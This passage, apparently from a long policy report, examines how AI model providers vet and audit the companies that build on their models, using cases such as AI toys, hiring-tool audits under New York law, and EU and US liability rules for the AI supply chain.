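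One famous case also gives a lopsided picture, because the public hears mostly about problems that outsiders find. OpenAI may have warned or suspended other toymakers without announcing it.

### How five providers vetted a toymaker

PIRG next tested what a developer has to disclose to get access by signing up with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and reported the results in March 2026. The first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

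Anthropic's platform was one of the three, along with Google's and OpenAI's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News report. Anthropic's question may still have been useful, because the company allows children's products if they have suitable safeguards. But its child safety guidelines reportedly never appeared for developers who signed up as individuals instead of organizations, and a one-person toy company could easily sign up as an individual.

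Google does not allow its API in any products for children, yet PIRG found five toys that claimed to use Gemini, and more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's models. These counts are uncertain because some sellers misspelled the model's name or claimed to use both companies' models. Some of the claims are probably false, since a well-known name helps sell a toy.

FoloToy openly sold teddy bears, so one question at sign-up about its product would have put it on a list for review, and someone at OpenAI could then have bought a bear and tested it. This method would not catch a developer who lied on the form. An ID check would have been less useful in FoloToy's case, because the risk came from its product, not from doubt about who the company was.

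OpenAI told PIRG that its rules for protecting minors apply to every developer and that it uses classifiers to help enforce them. It also says that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI* (2026), published by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, reproduces a letter in which two US senators used that warning against the toymakers and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them. The letter also questioned why OpenAI had agreed to work with the toy company Mattel.

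### Warning, limiting and cutting off

Once a provider has found a problem, it can choose among several responses.

| Response | What it stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer | Nothing until the developer acts | Nobody |
| Delay or refuse single answers | The flagged answers | Honest users whose questions look suspicious |
| Block one label | One person, until they open another account | Anyone who shares the label |
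| Suspend the developer | All use through that account | Every customer of the developer |

The best choice depends partly on where the fault lies. If one shopper tries to use the battery chatbot to write malicious software, blocking her label is enough. Blocking a label would have been pointless for Kumma, because the fault was in the bear and the label would have belonged to a child. OpenAI could have warned FoloToy and given it a week to fix the bear, but a week is a long time when children already have the toy. Suspension was reasonable in that case, even though it may have left some owners with a bear that could not talk.

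For most faults in a legitimate product, a warning with a short deadline seems better than immediate suspension. The software firm may not know that its chatbot has been giving bad advice, and it can correct the instructions in minutes. Suspending it immediately would punish hundreds of shops for an error they could not see. The case for acting before investigating is strongest when an error could kill many people, as with help in making a biological weapon, and when delaying an answer would do little damage if the suspicion proved wrong.

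For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also refuse individual requests that look like suspicious security work, sometimes partway through an answer. A customer that believes OpenAI has wrongly limited its access can ask support to restore it before the seven-day period ends. That helps a large company with a contact at OpenAI more than it helps a two-person firm that depends on the chatbot for its income.

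Small research groups have a similar complaint about biology. On OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reported that ChatGPT refused to say whether cells become more acidic while a virus multiplies in them. The virologist paid for a personal account, but the university had no institutional account, which was needed to apply for trusted access. An immunology student in the United States had already shown OpenAI an ID but could not apply as an individual either.

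A few angry posts are not enough to show how often this happens, and they mostly concern ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, not the API. But giving access only to institutions would predictably exclude people like the posters. That rule is convenient for the provider because a university can vouch for hundreds of researchers at once. The student proposed vetting individuals every year, using background checks, academic records and publications. This would cost OpenAI more per person, though the company could charge a fee. It would also be fairer to scientists whose employers cannot afford an institutional account.

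Retailers, like model providers, can cut off a product. In late 2026, Amazon removed AI toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo and Miko, after a campaign by child safety groups. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling such toys. A shop can stop selling a toy without tracing which model it uses. But this does not affect toys that families already own, and the campaigners said Amazon had missed a few. The brands they listed did not include FoloToy, which has sold Kumma through its own website.

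### Who should tell whom

When Kumma failed, PIRG did most of the notifying, informing the companies and warning parents through its published report. OpenAI then confirmed the suspension to PIRG and reporters. A family that already owned the bear could easily have missed this news. In 2026, the groups campaigning against AI toys asked Amazon and eBay to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, according to Daily Voice.

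European data protection law has a more orderly procedure for data breaches. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell its customer without undue delay. The customer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Each company therefore notifies someone it already knows, without having to identify everyone else in the chain.

The same approach could work for dangerous answers. Suppose the software firm discovers that its chatbot told 40 shoppers a recalled battery was safe. It should tell the shop that day and send the transcripts, because the shop has the shoppers' addresses and can warn them. If the fault seems to come from the model, the firm should also tell the model provider, which can warn its other customers without naming the shop. The provider should tell the firm when a model change could affect safety advice.

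This arrangement fails if one company keeps quiet, as Unisys did when it learned of the breach at Perceptics. A firm may well hesitate to report its own mistake to a provider that could suspend it. Providers could encourage reporting by promising developers time to repair any fault they report promptly, unless people are in immediate danger. If companies also had to notify a regulator of serious harm, the warning would not depend on every company in the chain passing it on.

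End users can also provide warnings, since they are often the first to hear a bad answer. OpenAI advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. A parent who gets no reply from a toymaker might want to contact the model provider directly, but would need to know which company that is. In January 2026, more than 100 organizations and individuals complained to six toymakers that the companies did not make clear which models they used or how they had tested their toys, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). Printing the model provider's name and contact address on the box would be a cheap improvement, though a toy that lets its owner switch models would need to show the current model in its app.

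## Auditing the intermediaries

Many violations of a model provider's rules don't show up in API traffic. The software firm behind the bicycle shop's chatbot may have promised to delete conversations after 30 days, and the shop may owe its customers a notice that they are talking to AI. If both fail to do this, the provider still receives the same requests. An auditor can check the shop's website for the notice and search the firm's servers for old conversations. The firm also has more reason to meet its contractual duties if it expects an audit.

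### The odds of catching an offender

As an illustration, suppose a provider has 20 partners, two of which break the rules, and it audits four partners at random each year. The chance that all four audits land on honest partners is:

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 ≈ 0.63

The provider therefore has about a 37 percent chance of auditing at least one offender. CBP was in roughly this position, with more than 20 airlines and about four planned assessments a year. If auditors detect violations at only half the offenders they audit, the chance of catching anyone falls to about 19 percent.

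Rare audits can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In a second illustration, each partner has a 0.2 probability of an audit in a given year, and an auditor who visits an offender catches it half the time. An offender then has a 0.1 chance of paying the penalty. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of an audit × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

To deter a firm that saves $10,000 by breaking the rules, the penalty would need to be more than $100,000. It doesn't have to be a fine, since losing access to the model might cost the firm more than that. But a firm with only $30,000 to lose will treat a $100,000 penalty as a $30,000 one, as in Shavell's example. To deter that firm, the provider would have to raise the chance of catching it above one in three.

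The provider can improve its odds by choosing whom to audit. Suppose five of the 20 partners look risky, perhaps because they sell to children or have drawn complaints. With four audits, the provider checks three of those five and one of the other 15.

| Where the two offenders are | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|
| Both in the risky group | 90% |
| One in each group | 63% |
| Both in the other group | 13% |

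Sorting partners by risk helps a lot if the provider has judged the risks well, but works worse than choosing at random if the provider has judged them badly. Sorting also changes the penalties needed. A partner in the risky group has a 60 percent chance of an audit, so a penalty of just over three times its gain would deter it. In the other group, the chance is one in 15, so the penalty would have to be 30 times the gain. A provider should therefore keep some random audits in every group, partly to learn whether its sorting is accurate.

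These odds get much worse with thousands of customers. If a provider with 10,000 API customers made only four audits a year, the penalty would have to be 5,000 times the gain. Auditing a fifth of them at $20,000 each would cost $40 million. The obvious answer is to divide customers into tiers, with full audits for a few and cheaper checks for the rest.

### Shops that take cards

The payment card industry has long used tiers. A shop that accepts cards has an account with a bank called an acquirer, which connects to card brands such as Visa and Mastercard. The brands set up a council that publishes a common security standard, PCI DSS, for everyone who handles card data.

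Visa's *PCI DSS compliance* makes each acquiring bank responsible for ensuring that its merchants and their service providers meet the standard. If a merchant doesn't, Visa can charge the bank. Each bank therefore has a financial reason to check its own merchants, and Visa doesn't need to know every shop. A model provider could give its resellers a similar reason by charging them when their customers break the rules.

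Visa's *Compliance Validation* bases the tiers on the number of transactions and the risk to the payment system. Under the usual tiers, described in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year need an on-site audit. Those with fewer than 1 million fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a remote scan, in which software probes their website for weaknesses. Mastercard lets its largest merchants use a certified assessor from their own staff instead of an outside one. A brand or bank can move a merchant to a stricter tier at any time, though the standards company BSI says this is very rare.

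Merchants buy their own scans. To test these scans, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop, planted 35 types of security fault in it and ordered scans from six services priced from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six issued certificates while the shop still had serious faults. Some did so even after detecting faults that should have meant automatic failure. The team then ran its own, less intrusive scan on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification.

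A scanning company that gives its customers failing results may lose them to a more lenient competitor, which could explain why some scanners passed a site despite finding faults in it. This incentive is a weaker explanation for the faults they missed, since none of the approved scanners detected SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Some of the software may simply have been poor.

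Six of the planted faults concerned stored data, such as card numbers saved in readable form. No remote scan can find these, so the system relies on smaller merchants' answers to the questionnaire. A remote test would also miss an airline's copied photos or a software firm's forgotten transcripts.

On-site audits can examine storage, but they can fail too. The retailer Target officially complied with the standard in 2013, when it leaked data from 40 million payment cards. Visa sensibly may waive its charges if a forensic investigation finds no sign that the merchant was breaking the standard before or during the breach, so a certificate alone is not enough to avoid them.

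### Banks and their suppliers

US banks rely on outside firms for work such as payment processing and customer service. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in June 2023, starts from the principle that a bank is as responsible for outsourced work as for its own. The guidance is not binding, but examiners look at how well each bank supervises its suppliers.

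The regulators expect closer checks where a supplier's failure could seriously harm customers or the bank. A contract generally provides for independent audits of the supplier and its relevant subcontractors, and should specify who pays for them. The auditor may examine the supplier's security, performance or finances. A bank can accept the supplier's existing report, send its own auditors or share a review with other banks. In each case, it still has to judge whether the results apply to the service it uses. If the bank hires an assessment firm, it has to supervise that firm as a supplier too.

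This works less well when the supplier has more power than the bank. Many small banks depend on core providers, companies that run the central systems for customers' accounts. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' concern that these companies sometimes give banks little information and can disrupt banks' checks on them. *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes banks that lack the power to negotiate. The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank in this position consider another supplier or negotiate jointly with other banks. A small software firm that wanted to audit a large model provider would be in a similar position, but without a regulator to take up its complaint.

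In September 2026, the regulators proposed a shorter replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), they want to reduce "check-the-box exercises" and let banks rely more on joint reviews. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until December 16.

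The proposal would also let banks skip detailed lists of low-risk suppliers, such as firms that do clerical work. This would save effort, but a supplier can easily add a language model to clerical work. A bank without a detailed list could overlook the change, much as the IRS overlooked ID.me's use of AI.

### Security reports on cloud firms

Software and cloud companies often answer customers' security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the company's security controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor. One report can serve thousands of customers, which is far cheaper than each customer sending its own auditors.

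Many customers don't look closely at what they receive. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* suggests that few buyers request the full report, which can run to 80 pages, and that even fewer read it. Chio, chief executive of the technology company Coverbase, similarly describes buyers who relax and move on once they have the report. Buyers may also expect too much from the report. A software firm could pass a security audit even though its chatbot tells people to charge a recalled battery overnight, because the auditor examined who could get into the firm's systems, not what the chatbot said.

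Delve is a startup that helps companies obtain audit reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of faking much of the process by inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). ComplianceHub.Wiki describes more than 490 leaked draft reports as essentially identical.

Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain matching text, but not invented evidence, which is the more serious charge. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the allegations are true, the companies that relied on the certificates may be the ones who face legal trouble.

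### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies audits directly to AI. Employers that use software that largely decides who gets hired or promoted must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

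*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites earlier research that found the required public reports from only 5 percent of employers. The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's result, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other judgments. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can rarely check.

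The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

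The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by posing as members of the public and calling the city's 311 information line. Nine of their 12 calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

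Twelve calls are a small sample, but a job applicant would probably give up after one. A fine of $1,500 a day would worry most employers, but it deters little if almost nobody gets caught.

The department had also picked a poor sample. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies because they had published audits, so the review could not catch employers that had ignored the law completely. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why so few people complain.

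### What an employer cannot test

New York law puts every duty on the employer rather than the vendor that built the tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi, who reviewed existing research and three AI laws, argue that this makes employers legally responsible for software they cannot inspect. Vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit.

An employer can still test the tool itself by sending it pairs of invented resumes that differ only in the name, or by counting whom it selects from the employer's own applicants. But the employer cannot examine the vendor's training data or see how the tool weighs each answer. If candidates arrive through a platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed, the employer also may not know whom the platform filtered out first, because the platform has no duty to share that data. The vendor can also update the tool right after the annual audit.

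Combining parts from different vendors can create a problem that tests of each part would miss. Suppose one program reads resumes and discards those it cannot parse, and another ranks the rest. The first accepts women's resumes 90 percent as often as men's, and the second advances the remaining women 85 percent as often as the remaining men. Each program meets the four-fifths rule's 80 percent threshold, but together they advance women only 76.5 percent as often as men (0.90 × 0.85), which is below the threshold.

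Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong for detecting bias. An auditor who knew each applicant's sex and which applicants advanced could calculate the 76.5 percent without understanding either program. Finding the cause is harder because it requires results from each step, which may be split among two vendors and an employer.

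Even completed audits can omit important information. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits filed under the New York law, which found missing demographic data and unclear methods. An auditor who lacks the sex or race of many applicants may report a reassuring ratio that covers only a fraction of the applicant pool.

### Audit methods for API customers

A model provider could start checking its customers by buying their products anonymously. PIRG tested AI toys in roughly this way, and the comptroller's test calls worked on the same principle. A tester would visit the bicycle shop's website as an ordinary shopper, look for the AI notice and ask about a recalled battery. The software firm could not prepare for the visit, and the test would cost very little.

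A test purchase could also reveal which companies stand between the provider and a product. The tester would type an unusual phrase into the chatbot, and the provider would search its traffic for that phrase. A match would show which account had carried the conversation. When OpenAI was unsure whether Alilo's bunny used its models, it could have tried this method. The method fails if a cloud platform does not share the traffic with the provider, or if the provider has agreed not to store it, unless someone checks for the phrase as the traffic passes through.

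Rare faults are harder to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who holds 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance would take about 3,000 conversations. Software can hold that many, but the provider would need the firm's permission because the traffic could overwhelm a small shop's service.

Test purchases don't work for products the public cannot buy, such as a bank's internal assistant, and they reveal little about what happens to data afterwards. In both cases, the model provider would need to ask the intermediary for evidence. Visa accepts a short signed statement from many large service providers but reserves the right to demand the full report behind it. A model provider could do the same. It could also occasionally ask for specific records, such as every complaint about a shop's chatbot on a date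 the provider picks, because inventing a day's records on short notice is much harder than writing a policy.

The provider could compare some of an intermediary's evidence with its own records. If a recruitment firm reports that a person reviewed all 200 of its AI recommendations last month, but the provider processed 5,000 of the firm's requests to evaluate candidates, someone should ask about the difference. There may be a good explanation, since one recommendation can take several requests.

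Proving that a firm has deleted data is harder, because the firm could always have another copy. An auditor could give the chatbot a made-up name and a new email address, then search the firm's systems for them after the deletion date. Finding them would prove a violation, while a search that found nothing would be weaker evidence that the data was deleted, though still better than the firm's word.

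A software firm that uses models from three providers shouldn't need three separate audits. The providers could agree on one set of tests, have an independent auditor run them, and share the results. Each provider would then add its own checks only where its rules differ. Banks may soon have something similar. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, for an independent body to help certify banks' suppliers. However, a careless shared audit would mislead every provider that relied on it.

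### Cost, trade secrets and paper compliance

It would make no sense to require a full audit of every developer. If the software firm pays $24,000 a year for its model, a $20,000 audit would nearly double that cost. Tiers solve most of this problem. The table below uses invented prices for a provider with 10,000 customers.

| Customers | Yearly check | Cost of each check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
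| 50 with the highest risk, such as large resellers and makers of children's toys | Full audit of every customer | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,950 with medium risk | Evidence from one in ten | $2,000 | $390,000 |
| 8,000 others | Automated test conversations with each product | $20 | $160,000 |

The total is $1.55 million, compared with $40 million for full audits of a fifth of all customers. The provider would have to sort customers by what their products do as well as how much they use the model. Card companies rely heavily on transaction volume, which is easy to count, but a toymaker with a few hundred buyers may need closer attention than a large company that translates catalogs.

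Charging audited firms for their audits may strain a small developer, while a large rival would barely notice the cost. The provider could pay instead, though it would probably pass the cost on to all its customers through higher prices. Having the provider pay seems fairer for random audits, since the firms selected have done nothing to prompt them. It also stops firms from shopping around for a lenient auditor, although the provider may prefer not to hear bad news about a profitable customer.

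Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what an auditor reveals than to refuse an audit. An auditor can measure a hiring tool's selection rates without seeing its code, and can inspect confidential files without publishing them. The software firm has good reason to worry about an audit by the provider's own staff, because the provider may sell a competing chatbot and could learn how the firm built its product. An independent auditor who reports only violations would largely remove that risk. A large employer could refuse to buy a hiring tool from any vendor that won't allow testing, though a small one may not have that choice.

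Paper compliance is the most serious of the three objections, because an audit that checks only documents can be worse than none. Perceptics had all the required clauses and training records when its employees copied the border photos. A buyer who sees a clean report may stop checking. A firm that spends money on real safeguards also gets the same certificate as one that spends it on paperwork.

Test purchases and surprise requests for records make faking harder, but somebody also has to check the auditors. Rahaman and colleagues showed a practical way to do this by planting known faults in a shop and counting how many the scanners reported. Model providers could set up a few decoy products with missing AI notices, undeleted conversations and bad battery advice, then order audits of them. An auditor who approved a decoy with obvious faults would lose the right to issue reports. Decoys would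 cost money to build, and providers would have to keep replacing them as auditors learned to recognize them.

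## How the law divides duties and liability

An auditor can only check duties that somebody has. A law can bind companies that have no contract with each other, and it can give rights to outsiders such as the courier whom the chatbot accuses of theft. Two European Union laws assign duties and liability for losses along the AI supply chain. The United States has mostly left these decisions to judges, who apply rules developed for employees, drugs and machine parts.

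### Three roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the word "provider" both for companies that supply a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and for companies that supply an AI system, a finished product that may contain someone else's model. In the bicycle shop's chain, the software firm is normally the system's provider and the shop is the deployer. But a shop that orders a custom chatbot and launches it under its own name may count as the system's provider.

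A model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must look for large-scale dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

The duties of providers and deployers depend on what the system is for. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and evaluating workers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, design it so that people can supervise it, and write instructions for deployers. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and warn the provider if something goes wrong.

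The shop's chatbot is probably not high-risk. If so, the software firm's main duty is to make sure shoppers know they are talking to a machine, and the shop has very few duties. The Act does not require either to report dangerous battery advice. A cloud platform that only resells access to a model also has few duties, because the Act's rules for distributors concern high-risk systems.

These rules do not protect the courier either. If his employer used AI to evaluate couriers, the system would be high-risk and the employer would have to tell him about it. But the shop's chatbot is a customer service tool, and the delivery company does not deploy it by reading a note the chatbot wrote.

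The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the new timetable along with the transparency duties that took effect the same summer. The main dates are now these:

| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Model providers' documentation and copyright duties | August 2, 2025, with two more years for models already on the market |
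| Telling people that they are talking to AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the model providers' duties | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed by use, such as hiring tools | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as elevators | August 2, 2028 |

For the next year, then, European law regulates the model provider more heavily than the company that uses its model to screen job applicants.

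### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, deployer or other company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. The companies may agree to divide the duties differently.
- It modifies the system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

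Suppose the shop receives 300 applications for a mechanic's job and has the customer service chatbot rank them. The shop has changed the chatbot's purpose, so once the high-risk rules apply, the shop will need a risk management system and technical documentation for software it did not write. The software firm, as the original provider, must normally help by sharing information and giving reasonable technical access. But it has no duty to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the instructions could be enough to do that.

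The shop would then have the legal duties and the liability, but no way to inspect or repair the product. This does not work as a way of dividing responsibilities, but it makes more sense as a deterrent. The chatbot was designed to answer questions about bicycles, and the shop can comply by not using it to rank applicants.

The law gives more help to a company that sets out to build a high-risk system. It requires a written agreement between the company and its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and assistance each supplier will give. The agreement works like a flow-down clause in reverse, making the supplier answerable to its customer. Standard click-through terms might not satisfy this requirement, so model providers may have to offer hiring-software companies better terms.

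Adapting a model rarely makes a company the provider of the model itself. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company becomes the provider when its adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An integrator that trains a frontier model on a few thousand of its own support conversations will use far less than that.

### Software as a product

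The AI Act gives regulators power over companies but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. In Europe, that right comes partly from product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Some summaries give December 9, the date in the text before the EU corrected it in May.

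The directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's product under its own brand is also a manufacturer. The preamble also covers software that runs in the cloud, so the rules still apply to a model rented out through an API. When the software firm builds the model into its chatbot, the model becomes a component.

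The directive then deals with several problems that earlier sections found in contracts and monitoring.

- **Components.** The maker of a finished product is liable for defects in the components it chose to include. The maker of a defective component is liable as well, unless it proves that the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions it received from the product's maker.
- **Joint liability.** If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them. They can sort out their shares afterwards.
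- **Unknown suppliers.** If the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor for a name. A distributor that fails to name such a company or its own supplier within one month becomes liable itself.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer remains liable for software that it still controls, including a missing update that the product needed to stay safe.
- **Contracts.** No contract term can limit what a company owes the victim.

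The one-month rule is a good answer to the accountability horizon because nobody needs to map the whole chain. Each company has a reason to keep a record of whom it bought from, so the victim can trace the chain upward one supplier at a time.

The victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, which is hard when other companies hold the evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help her win. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

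A company can only disclose evidence it has. A model provider that agreed to zero data retention may have no record of the conversation, and it is unclear whether a court would hold the missing record against the provider.

The directive covers injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover other financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent hurts someone, but not if it wastes the customer's money. The courier's lost wages are also outside the directive, unless the accusation made him ill.

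It is also unclear whether the law covers advice from a chatbot. The preamble excludes information, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that harmful advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. A software firm could argue that its chatbot's answer about a battery is likewise information. A claimant could reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper printing a columnist's words, produces its answer by running software, which can be defective. No court has yet ruled on these arguments under the new rules.

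The EU had planned a second law to help people who sue over a company's carelessness with AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain. The European Parliament is split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until such rules return, claims like the courier's depend on each country's own law.

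### How many countries are ready

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers writing on a blog for corporate defense lawyers, reviewed the progress of all 27 countries as of September.

| Progress by September 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 (Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania) |
| Draft law | 12 |
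| First steps, no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria had finished public consultation on a draft, but Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small software companies.

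A directive does not bind private companies by itself. If a defective chatbot hurts someone in a country that has missed the deadline to implement the directive, the victim has to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws also differ. Finland will not let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from their drafts, so a victim there might need to show only that proof is difficult, not excessively difficult. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this, and they expect victims to sue in the country whose rules suit them best.

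Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may also bring an old product under the new rules. A chatbot whose model changes every few months might not stay under the old rules for long.

### American rules for component makers

The United States has no general law on liability for AI, and product liability is mostly state law. State courts have long decided when the maker of a component is liable for someone else's finished product. Under the usual rule, the maker is liable if the component itself is defective, like a bolt that snaps under a normal load, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product and the combination was dangerous. Otherwise, the maker does not have to check what its customers build.

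This rule suits standard API access fairly well. If the software firm forgets to connect its chatbot to the list of recalled batteries, the model is like a sound bolt in a badly designed machine. The rule is harder to apply when the model receives the recall notice and still calls the battery safe. A model has no specification comparable to a bolt's rated load, and every model makes some mistakes, so a court would have to decide how many wrong answers make a general-purpose model defective.

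The second situation is more likely to apply to a provider that works closely with a large customer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed. She allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI's product.

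A rule that holds a provider liable for participating in a customer's design could discourage it from helping customers with safety, since an engineer who reviews the design is participating in it. Courts can reduce this effect by distinguishing advice from joint design, as they have done with parts suppliers who merely follow a buyer's specifications.

Free-speech protection for an AI product's words could also block many claims. The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that such words are protected speech, as quoted in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026). The parties settled, so no jury or appeal court tested either point. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Families with later claims may find that the company closest to the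 users has little left to pay them, so it matters more whether a court would hold its supplier liable.

### Relying on the customer to warn

A drug company generally warns doctors about side effects, and the doctors warn patients. American courts accept this because a doctor knows the patient and can judge the risk. Many states apply a similar rule to industrial supplies. California's Supreme Court set out its version in a 2016 asbestos case. Under that version, a supplier has met its duty to warn if it adequately warned its customer or sold to one who already knew of the danger, and it actually and reasonably relied on that customer to warn the product's users.

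A model provider has a good argument that it must rely on its customers, because it cannot reach a shopper on a bicycle shop's website. Whether its reliance is reasonable depends on the customer. A hospital with its own safety staff resembles the doctor, but a two-person software firm that signed up with a credit card does not. A provider that asks no questions at sign-up can hardly show that it considered the difference.

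The warning must also be adequate. Telling every customer that answers may be wrong is too general, like telling a doctor that drugs may have side effects. If the provider's own tests show that its model tends to overlook recall notices in long conversations, the provider must tell the software firm about that specific problem. The rule covers only warnings, so it doesn't protect a provider whose model is defective in some other way.

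### Agency and the Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. Workday was not his prospective employer, but US employment law also covers an employer's agents, meaning those who act on its behalf.

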